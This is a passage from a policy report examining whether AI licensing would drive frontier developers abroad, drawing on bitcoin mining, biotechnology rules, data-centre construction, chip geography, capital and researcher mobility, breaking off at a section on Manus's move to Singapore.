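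The most recent estimate is from June 2026. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China third in the world with 12.2% of computing power, or about 115 exahashes per second. That share is down from 14.1% in late 2025, and the decline followed a crackdown in Xinjiang that December. Even so, China's computing power is roughly three times what the Cambridge figures imply for January 2022, because the whole network has grown so much. (The two estimates use different methods, and newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity, so the number of machines has probably grown less.)

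Hidden mining at home weakens the ban even though it is not leakage, and any estimate of the effect of an AI licence would also have to account for this kind of evasion.

Local officials may also tolerate much of this mining. Xinjiang produces cheap power that it cannot send to other provinces, and miners readily buy it. The December crackdown quickly took about 13% of Chinese capacity offline, which suggests that the authorities can find a good deal of this mining when they want to.

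### Why AI data centres are harder to move and hide

Mining machines are much smaller than the equipment in an AI data centre. The Antminer S19, a common mining machine at the time of the ban, weighs about 14 kilograms and draws a little over three kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. Its owner can put it on a shelf, plug it in and cool it with fans. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips introduced in 2024, weighs well over a tonne, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A developer could still fly these cabinets abroad, since a large cargo aircraft can carry dozens of them, but it would be harder to secure a building there with the power supply and plumbing to run them.

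Networking matters more. Mining machines hardly need to communicate with one another, because each makes its own guesses and sends back only an occasional result over an ordinary internet connection, so a miner loses very little by splitting 10,000 machines among 100 sheds. Chips training a large AI model work on one shared calculation and must constantly exchange results over very fast links. Developers can divide a training run among several large sites, but dividing it among hundreds of sheds would slow it badly.

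An AI developer could move its equipment only in large blocks. A mining company can ship its machines a container at a time, and each one starts earning the day it is plugged in. A tenth of a training cluster, however, would take ten times as long to train the newest model, which is too slow to be useful. Data centres also have contracted customers and need to run with fewer interruptions than mines do, as ChinaTechNews' *The Last Cheap Watt* (2026) points out. Mines can switch off instantly when electricity is short, but an executive quoted by Philpot thinks AI sites cannot yet do this.

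Total power use doesn't reliably show how easily an operation can be hidden. According to Philpot, modern mining machines use 14 to 17 joules for every trillion guesses, or hashes, and older ones use 25 or more. At 14 to 25 joules, China's 115 exahashes per second would need between 1.6 and 2.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Miners have kept this load running despite a formal ban and a capable police force, although some officials may have ignored it. The largest AI campuses also use about a gigawatt, but at a single site with its own substations and cooling plant. A utility would almost certainly notice such a customer, as would anyone looking at satellite photographs.

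A small AI project would be easier to hide. Someone modifying a published model may need only a few cabinets of chips, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building and use no more power than a small cryptocurrency mine. The mining record is therefore a better guide to what might happen to small developers under a strict licence than to what a frontier developer could do.

Former mines could make moving somewhat easier in future. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, according to Philpot, mainly because they already control land with large grid connections, which they can keep using after replacing the machines. Paraguay, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and Norway are all among the ten largest mining countries, so each has sites that a developer could convert. The conversion would still require new cooling, backup power,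 fast networks and AI chips, most of which are in the United States, whereas miners in 2021 needed little more than a simple building and electricity.

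## What biotechnology rules did to the location of research

The best-documented biotechnology rules caused only small moves abroad, far smaller than the rush of bitcoin miners out of China. A Harvard team took one experiment to England for a month, a German company moved the headquarters of its plant division to North Carolina, and a New York doctor sent a modified embryo to Mexico. Still, some of the people who went abroad escaped oversight they would have had at home, which may have made their work more dangerous.

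### The race to make human insulin

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing genes from one species into the DNA of another. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could spread among people. In 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) replaced this voluntary pause with guidelines. These defined four levels of containment, from P1, which was roughly equivalent to a hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

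According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, the guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money for the research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, so private companies in most of the country could ignore the guidelines.

Three teams were then competing to make bacteria produce human insulin, which diabetics could use in place of insulin from cattle and pigs. Two of them, at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), worked with natural human genetic material, for which the guidelines required a P4 laboratory. Stern (1995) explains in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that most of the suitable laboratories belonged to military germ-warfare centres and were very hard to get into.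 The third team, at the start-up Genentech, built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA.

| Team | Source of the gene | Where it worked in 1978 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Human genetic material | Porton Down, a British military research centre, for a month | Failed |
| UCSF | Human genetic material | A French facility of its sponsor, the drug company Eli Lilly | Failed |
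| Genentech | Chemical synthesis | California | Made human insulin on 24 August |

Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, reported in Harvard's student newspaper that the Harvard team could do the experiment only in Britain "because of less stringent regulations". The team's leader, Walter Gilbert, remembered a different reason. In DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he says they went to Porton Down to get access to a P4 laboratory. They showered on the way in and out and had gas masks ready in case of an alarm, so they do not seem to have been escaping strict containment. The American rules had created a need for P4 laboratories, and the team could not get into one at home. Gilbert had already dealt with a milder shortage by using a P3 laboratory at MIT for a year while Harvard finished its own (The Harvard Crimson, 1978).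 An AI licensing body that required tests in specialised facilities could create the same problem if there were too few of them.

The UCSF trip fits the view that researchers went abroad to escape strict rules a little better, since Stern describes the French containment rules as slightly more lax. Both trips failed at least partly because of contaminated samples. The Harvard team's human material contained a trace of rat DNA, so its work at Porton Down produced the code for rat insulin. The team planned to try again in January 1979, but in December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments, which probably removed much of the reason to travel.

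The rules also influenced Genentech, which won the insulin race. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that its co-founder, Herbert Boyer, turned to synthetic genes partly because he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Synthetic genes also avoided much of the supposed hazard, because the NIH worried mainly about unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA, and a gene that chemists assemble to order should contain none. The guidelines' most important effect on the insulin race may therefore have been a change of method within California.

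Scientists could also break the rules without moving abroad. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* describes how Axel Ullrich of UCSF cloned the rat insulin gene in early 1977 using a plasmid (a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. Ullrich had apparently misunderstood the difference. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid, which was technically inferior and less safe. The NIH office in charge described itself as "desperately understaffed", and in this case its slow procedure made the work slightly more hazardous.

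The guidelines probably didn't make Americans much safer, because there seems to have been little danger to remove. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had used the technique over more than ten years and that nobody had demonstrated a hazard. Even judged by the fears of 1978, the trip to Porton Down caused almost no leakage, since the team worked under the kind of containment the NIH wanted.

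### Penalties for an experiment in Israel and Italy

In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and the other in Italy. American rules still applied to him there. The NIH guidelines covered any experiment using molecules made with federal money. Separate rules on human subjects covered researchers at any institution that had signed an agreement with the government, wherever they worked and whoever paid. Cook-Deegan records that Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants early. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to many of his research proposals.

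The government could punish Cline without a foreign court's help because he still wanted a career and grants in the United States. A licence that bound American AI companies wherever they trained their models would rely on a similar hold over them. However, Cline's penalties came after his two patients had taken the risk.

The Cline case also led the NIH to review gene-therapy trials in advance, which gave later researchers a legal way to do such work in the United States. The NIH's committee had considered 149 trials by December 1996. This legal route may have discouraged further trips abroad as much as the fear of punishment did.

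### BASF and the European market for modified crops

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would stop developing genetically modified crops intended solely for European markets and move the headquarters of BASF Plant Science from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* reported this as a transfer of the company's biotechnology research to the United States. BASF's own announcement, which the campaign site GMWatch reproduced, described a more limited move, with plans to strengthen research in Ghent and Berlin as well as in North America.

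The job figures also suggest that the move was partial. According to eFeedLink (2012), staff numbers at Limburgerhof would fall from 157 to 11, and closing two other sites, in Germany and Sweden, would cut 63 more jobs. BASF expected to lose only 140 jobs in Europe overall, so about 70 of the 209 jobs cut at these sites presumably went to its other European sites. The loss of 140 jobs also does not mean that 140 people moved to Raleigh.

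The headquarters was still in North Carolina in September 2013, when BASF opened a $33 million expansion of its site there (BASF, 2013). But the new buildings also served the company's insecticide research, so that figure is a poor measure of what Europe lost.

Regulation was only part of BASF's reason for leaving. The company complained of a "lack of acceptance" of modified crops in many parts of Europe. Its plant-science chief, Peter Eckes, cited the social and political climate as well as regulatory conditions, according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). BASF continued the approval procedures already under way for its modified potatoes, which suggests that the procedures alone had not driven it out. A company has little reason to develop a crop for shoppers who will not eat it, even if the rules are lenient.

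Europe lost skilled jobs when BASF moved the research to Raleigh, but there was no obvious leakage, since European fields were no more exposed to modified crops than before. A crop developed in Raleigh still needs approval before European farmers can plant it, and BASF halted the products it had designed for those farmers.

Foreign drug companies put up with the FDA for the sake of American sales, but BASF saw little prospect of selling modified crops in Europe, so the threat of losing access to that market had little effect on it. A condition on market access influences companies only while they think they can meet it and still make money. If an AI licence were nearly impossible to get, foreign developers would have no reason to adjust their practices to its terms, and American developers would have less reason to stay.

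### Embryos made in New York and implanted in Mexico

Some inherited diseases come from faults in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. To avoid passing on a fault, a doctor can move the mother's chromosomes into a donor egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own chromosomes removed, and then fertilise the egg. In 2016 a group led by John Zhang, of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, reported the birth of a child in Mexico after this procedure.

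Zhang moved only the last step abroad. In a letter to him, the FDA (2017) noted that by his own account he had made the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico for implantation. Implanting it in the United States required the FDA's permission, which he could not have got. Since December 2015 a rider to the federal budget has stopped the agency from accepting applications for trials with embryos that carry deliberate heritable changes. This made the permission requirement amount to a ban, and the FDA had to decline when Zhang asked in April 2016 to discuss a trial.

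The FDA could still object to what Zhang had done in New York, and it told him that no one could legally perform such research in the United States and that his export of the embryo had not met the legal conditions. Zhang had promised not to use the technique in the country again to support foreign procedures until the FDA authorised a trial, but his companies kept advertising it. According to BioEdge, he and his colleagues set up a clinic in Guadalajara, and New Hope offered to take women there for about $80,000.

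The FDA would have much less to object to if a doctor carried out every step in Mexico, so enforcement against the steps that remain in the United States may encourage people to move the whole procedure. Mexican law could also have been an obstacle. *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Ishii, 2017) examines whether the procedure was legal there.

Companies that want to edit the genes of embryos face the same boundary between the laboratory and the clinic. Stanford law professor Hank Greely said in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute forbids editing human embryos, though a few states have strict laws. The FDA's authority begins when someone puts the embryo into a patient. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo remains illegal in the United States and many other countries (Undark, 2026). So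 a company can do years of research at home before it has any legal reason to leave. Origin Genomics, for example, is testing its technology on cells in New York City (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

Preventive, a San Francisco company, may pursue its first pregnancies from edited embryos abroad. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that the company was exploring other jurisdictions for its research, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Preventive executives said privately that they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. The company has raised nearly $30 million and says it will establish that editing is safe before selling it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a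 Financial Times report.

These are still plans, and two similar companies have already closed. The founder of Bootstrap Bio expected that its first customers might be couples travelling to countries with loose fertility rules, but he could not raise enough money to continue. Manhattan Genomics dissolved after its founders disagreed over where to operate. One of them, Cathy Tie, later started Origin Genomics.

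The bans on embryo editing seem to have prevented more work than they have displaced, partly because so many countries have them and partly because investors are wary. One venture capital firm told the Financial Times that it was staying away for ethical reasons, so the law is not the only deterrent. But the bans do little to protect families who travel. American parents who go abroad for an edited embryo bring home a child who may have been harmed by the procedure and may pass the change on to later generations.

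### How displacement can make work more dangerous

Research can escape government oversight without moving abroad. Under federal rules from the 1970s, the government could fund research on in vitro fertilisation only after review by a national ethics board. The board lost its budget and closed in 1980, so no project could qualify for funding. Research continued at private centres, funded by patients' fees and donations, much as stem-cell research later continued on private money. Cook-Deegan quotes a 1988 finding by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that the resulting moratorium on federal funding had eliminated the government's "most direct line of authority" over the field. By withholding money, the government lost control of the research and had trouble even monitoring it. This is evidence of weaker oversight, but it does not establish that more patients were harmed.

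The teams that leave may also be riskier than average, because a laboratory that expects to fail an inspection has more reason to go abroad than one that already meets the rules. Splitting a procedure between countries adds another risk, because the authorities in each may see only part of it. Someone inspecting Zhang's laboratory in New York would have learned little about the patient's care in Mexico.

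A small amount of displaced work can therefore undo much of a rule's benefit. Suppose ten laboratories in one country each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous virus that would spread worldwide. The government bans the research. Nine laboratories stop, and the tenth moves to a country without inspections, where its chance of a release rises to 5%. The expected number of releases falls from 0.10 a year to 0.05. Only a tenth of the work has moved, but leakage is 50%. If the chance abroad were above 10%, the ban would have made the world less safe.

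Research that moves abroad can also become safer. Gilbert's team had better containment at Porton Down than its usual laboratory could have provided, so a similar calculation for that trip might show a lower risk abroad. Before a government counts a departure as a failure of its rule, it needs to know who will inspect the work in the new country and what those inspectors can require.

Governments that fund hazardous research in other countries face a related choice about whether to continue. Ending the grants will stop a project that has no other funding. But if another funder with looser requirements takes over, the project will continue and the first government can no longer require safety measures as a condition of its funding.

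An AI licence could give the most careless developers the strongest reason to leave, as a laboratory inspection can for the most careless laboratories. The few developers that left could then account for a larger share of the danger than of the industry, unless they were too small to build the most capable models.

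## What a frontier AI developer would have to move

The Harvard team that went to England in 1978 could borrow a laboratory for a month. A frontier AI developer that wanted to leave the United States would have to find data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, the electricity to run them, tens of billions of dollars a year and people who know how to build the models. Replacing the chips and electricity would be hardest, and would probably take two years or more even in a country eager to help. Money and people move more easily. A developer can also stay where it is and rent a foreign data centre for one training run, which is much easier than moving the company.

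### Where the chips are and who owns them

The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its figures are based on known clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The Chinese figure was probably too low, because China discloses little about its data centres. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used the same data and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound.

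Epoch AI has since found a more complete method. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where the chips go next. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new computing power was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many were weaker models.

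| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| New computing power, first half of 2026 | 78% | – |
| Owned by companies from the country, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest owners only) | just over 5% |

The 75% and 72% estimates use different methods and cover different periods, so the difference between them does not mean that the United States lost ground.

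The last row of the table shows ownership, which can differ from location. A Microsoft data centre in Sweden counts toward Sweden's share of the world's chips by location but toward America's share by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, with Google holding about a quarter. The figure for Chinese companies leaves out smuggled chips and any they rent abroad.

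OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from these companies and a few smaller ones, such as CoreWeave, so they would have few data centres to sell before leaving but also few chips to take with them.

The present shares could change quickly, because companies have not yet bought most of the chips they will be using in a few years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grows at the same rate for two more years, it will be about six times as large (2.5 × 2.5), and 84% of it will come from chips that nobody has bought yet. If only half of those went to the United States, the American share would fall from 72% to about 54%, though so far it has been rising.

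### How much computing power a developer would have to replace

Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and Anthropic's true figure could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.7 million.

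Buyers worldwide had acquired about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If 72% were in the United States and 10% in China, all other countries had about 3.6 million. Anthropic would have needed a third of those, and OpenAI nearly half. Other customers were already using these chips at sites in many countries. American cloud companies owned a good many of them. A developer with enough money could have outbid some of those customers, but it could not have gathered the chips in one place.

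To illustrate the problem, Leicht compares Amazon's Project Rainier, a single 2.2-gigawatt campus in Indiana, with EuroHPC, Europe's public computing programme. Rainier was due to give Anthropic around a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, while all of EuroHPC's supercomputers together have roughly 57,000 AI chips. These counts slightly exaggerate the gap because a Trainium2 is less powerful than an H100. Epoch AI estimates Rainier's capacity at about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, still almost nine times the European total if each European chip matches an H100.

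Leicht's comparison also leaves out Europe's private data centres. But *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appeared to contain less computing power than the Indiana campus.

A developer that lost its American compute before it had a replacement would fall behind quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If two equal companies were growing at that rate and one stopped growing for two years, it would have a sixteenth of its rival's compute. The developer would also have less to sell, because about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers. A developer that could keep renting in the United States until its foreign sites were ready would lose far less, but the government would have to tolerate this.

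When a suitable data centre already exists, a developer can take it over quickly. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, Musk's data centre in Memphis, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100 equivalents. Few sites of that size existed outside the United States and China, and even fewer had owners with no better use for them.

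### Construction times, electricity and the Gulf

A developer could instead build its own data centre. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use completed and announced projects to estimate how long a large data centre takes from final approval to first operation. The United Arab Emirates is fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, Britain at 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. These estimates exclude the time needed to obtain permits and a source of power, and a site needs about another year after opening to reach full capacity. A developer with every approval in hand today would therefore reach full capacity in late 2029 in the Emirates and in mid-2031 in Germany.

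Individual projects vary a great deal in how long they take. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had power within 13 months. The American company Colt opened a smaller data centre in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

Electricity causes most of the delay. New data centres can wait up to ten years for a grid connection in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany and five to seven in Britain, although waits in northern Virginia are no shorter than in Germany. Some builders avoid the queue by generating their own power from gas on site, which can save a year or more. But large gas turbines now take two to three years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

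Cheap power and tax breaks cannot easily make up for slow construction. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million over its life, while doubling electricity prices costs it $441 million. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost and have similar prices everywhere, so low wages or free land save a builder relatively little. The model depends on many debatable assumptions. It also excludes the value of staying ahead of other developers, so delay probably costs a frontier developer even more than the model implies.

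Several countries have plans for very large sites. The table lists some from Epoch AI's database, most of them based on announcements in 2025.

| Country | Project | Planned power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | US–Emirati campus, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 2030 |
| South Korea | Campus in the south-west | 3 GW | 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom | 1.5 GW | 2031 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1 GW | 2028 |
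| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1 GW | 2027 |

Some of these dates are little more than guesses, and some of the projects may never happen. When Leicht wrote in early 2026, the French project was still only a memorandum of understanding. The European Union also plans a group of AI "gigafactories", but he expected none to operate before 2028. If all five projects in the table are finished on time, they will total 11.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's internal forecast is for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, so the five projects together would provide roughly the capacity that OpenAI alone forecasts for that year, but up to four years later.

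The Gulf is the most plausible destination because its governments have money and energy and can order state-owned utilities to connect an AI site first. But a 2026 war between the United States and Iran made the region riskier. An Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre, Iran's military threatened OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi, and by one estimate the price of war insurance rose nineteen-fold. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model, an Emirati data centre is worth 3.5% more than an American one in peacetime. A short war would make it worth 1.7% less, and a long one 7.8% less. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns more generally that adversaries may increasingly see attacking data centres as a way to harm a rival.

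The Abu Dhabi campus might also offer little protection from American rules. The Emirati company G42 is building it, but several American companies will help operate it, and they have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the US government.

### Whether American moratoria are pushing data centres abroad

Local opposition could weaken America's advantage sooner than any foreign subsidy. American authorities passed 173 moratoria on new data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). In July New York became the first state to impose one, a one-year pause on sites of 50 megawatts or more (Hale, 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*). Residents object mainly to noise, water use and strain on the electricity supply, rather than to AI models.

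The November elections strengthened the opposition to data centres. Voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by 4 November (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). About 40% of the country's pending data-centre capacity is planned for states whose newly elected governors promised to stop or pause construction (Stock and Thornton, 2026, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting*). One of those states is Texas, where the fastest American projects have tended to be. Governors do not always keep such promises, and some would need their legislatures to agree.

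American companies are building data centres abroad. 虎嗅网's *AI基建加速外迁* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was considering at least 1.4 gigawatts of capacity in Australia, about as much as all the data centres now operating there have, and wanted one gigawatt of it by the end of 2027. Meta had announced a one-gigawatt site in Alberta, Canada, its largest outside the United States. The article attributes both plans to American power shortages and local opposition. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, expects companies to look to Latin America as well.

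It is much less clear that the moratoria are displacing construction. Companies that want every gigawatt they can get would build in Australia and Alberta even if no American town objected. A builder that loses a site in New York can also try another state, as stem-cell scientists tried California. Builders face opposition in Europe too. According to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026), protests have disrupted about $42 billion of investment there and $77 billion in the United States. Europe has far less AI computing power, so a larger share of its projects seems to be in trouble.

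America's share of new chips has risen to 78%, but it is too early to tell whether the moratoria have had an effect. Chips that arrived in early 2026 went into buildings that companies had mostly started in 2024 or early 2025, before the opposition spread. Any displacement would show up in the figures from about 2028, and it could be substantial. In Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's model, one extra year of delay drops the United States from the second most attractive location of ten to the fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

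President Trump may try to prevent this. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 23 November that he was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres abroad. If he succeeds while states keep restricting construction, developers will have fewer places to build.

Unlike a licence, a data-centre moratorium restricts buildings without setting safety conditions for the models trained in them. But if it sends data centres abroad, it weakens any federal licence that applies only to training in the United States. Moratoriums passed by town councils to protect their water supply could therefore make it harder for Congress to regulate AI.

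### Investors and the stock market

A frontier developer also needs investors who will pay its bills before the income arrives. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. America's biggest technology companies plan to spend some $670 billion on data centres and chips this year, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide. Much of this money helps OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly, because cloud companies pay for the buildings and chips and then rent them to the developers. A developer that broke with the American cloud companies would have to find someone else to finance its data centres as well as its losses.

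Leicht counted Anthropic's plan to go public among its ties to America, because moving would have meant a later, weaker listing in a city such as London. That tie ended on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic went public with an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its compute bill was reportedly about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $81 billion would cover more than three years of compute, although the bill is growing fast.

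The listing also tied Anthropic to shareholders who can sell at any moment. The market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. If news of a move abroad had cut the share price by 5%, shareholders would have lost about $88 billion, more than the value of the whole offering. Employees who hold shares would also have lost money, just when the company needed them to relocate.

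A company can list its shares in the United States without having its headquarters there. Spotify and the British chip designer Arm both trade in New York, and an AI developer could keep its American shareholders after moving abroad. Capital therefore seems less likely than compute to keep a developer in the country. American investors would probably finance a developer in Toronto if they thought it would have chips and customers and that the US government would tolerate it. The developer would save less tax than it might hope, because the United States generally continues to tax a company as American if its existing shareholders end up with at least 80% of its new foreign parent.

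This tie could loosen further by 2031. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and a developer that can pay for its own data centres has less need to please investors anywhere. Leicht also wants allied governments to use their sovereign wealth and pension funds as anchor investors. But if compute bills keep tripling, even those funds will be small relative to the bills.

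### Researchers and other staff

Frontier research can be done outside the United States. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American. A developer that moved would lose the staff who refused to go and the time the rest spent settling in.

Many of the researchers a frontier AI developer would ask to move have already emigrated once. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth of them, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, but 47% had taken their first degree in China and only 18% in the United States. In 2019, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China.

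As with the stem-cell papers, the share could have fallen without anyone leaving, because Chinese universities and companies were training and hiring many more researchers. The figures are also four years old and cover people who publish at conferences, and frontier developers now publish there less often.

Tracking of individual researchers suggests that few have left the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, after trade disputes, visa restrictions and investigations of Chinese scientists, 87 of them were still at American institutions.

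Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025. At about the same time, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, left Meta to start a company based in Paris. Neither was escaping an AI licensing requirement, since the United States did not have one. These cases show that a well-known researcher can find a good job or investors abroad, but neither researcher took a frontier developer's computing power with him.

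A researcher who moves also gives up a large choice of employers. *The geography of AI firms*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, identified 1,246 companies that produce AI in 32 economies. The United States had 700 of them, China had 250, and the other 30 economies averaged about ten each.

Companies move some skilled work abroad when they cannot bring staff into the country. The best evidence comes from the H-1B visa, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. In the 2004 fiscal year, the annual cap on new visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000. Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020) compared multinationals that had relied heavily on the visas with others that had not. It also used the lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when chance decided which employers got their visas. Companies that could not get enough visas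 hired more people at their existing foreign offices and opened new ones, mainly in Canada, India and China. They added fewer than one job abroad for each visa they failed to get.

These companies moved work abroad without moving their headquarters. Their response to visa limits is an imperfect guide to how developers would respond to licensing, because a company cannot overcome a visa refusal by meeting conditions, as a developer can with a licence. The study is more useful as a warning about how visa restrictions and licensing could interact. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions, initially for a year. If such measures lead developers to build up their teams in London or Toronto, those teams could take over a restricted project within five years, and hardly anyone would need to emigrate.

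### Training a model on rented foreign compute

A developer can move a training run abroad by sending only files, whereas Bitcoin miners had to ship their machines. The developer's engineers can stay in San Francisco and control chips in another country over the internet, as customers of cloud companies do every day.

The files are large but easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. A fast commercial connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in under half an hour, and 100 terabytes of training data in about a day.

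The developer would also need only part of its computing power abroad. In December 2025 the Abilene site had about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and drew a little over 200 megawatts, around a tenth of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using in total. If a frontier training run takes a site of that size, the developer could do its most important run abroad, outside a licence requirement that applies only in the United States, and keep the other nine tenths at home for experiments and serving customers. An earlier Epoch AI estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs suggests this split is realistic.

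Such a site is still hard to find, and the size needed keeps growing. If a training run continues to need about a tenth of OpenAI's capacity, it will take around a gigawatt by the end of 2027. A developer could rent a foreign site within months if one of the right size were free. Otherwise it would have to wait for one of the projects in the Gulf, India or France. While it waited, it would lose less than a company trying to move everything, because it could keep training at home under the licence.

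A developer that trains abroad risks having the host government seize its chips or try to copy its model. If it had promised its investors tight security, it would have to trust guards and technicians it had not chosen. These risks are probably not worth taking for a company that expects to get an American licence after a few weeks of tests, but they might be for one that expects a refusal.

Chinese companies already use chips in other countries. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions on users and uses. The rules have since begun to tighten. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes a new export rule and pending legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote use of chips as well as their shipment. Congress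 designed that bill with China in mind, but it shows that lawmakers have noticed that companies can use chips without being in the same country as them.

American cloud companies own much of the foreign compute that a developer could rent, so for now a rule for those companies would cover much of it. That may no longer be true by 2031. DataVolt and the state-backed company Humain plan to own large sites in Saudi Arabia, and Reliance plans to own one in India. If a developer rented from them, the American government would have no American owner to question and would have to rely on its power over the developer itself.

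## AI firms that left or threatened to, and how governments responded

No frontier developer has left the United States, although OpenAI has warned that strict rules could drive AI companies out of Europe and California. The clearest case of an AI company moving abroad is Manus, a small Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025. China did not stop the move, but nine months later it blocked the company's sale to Meta. The US government has never had to decide whether to let a frontier developer leave, but in June 2026 it cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models within hours, which suggests that it would be willing to intervene if one tried.

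### Manus's move to Singapore

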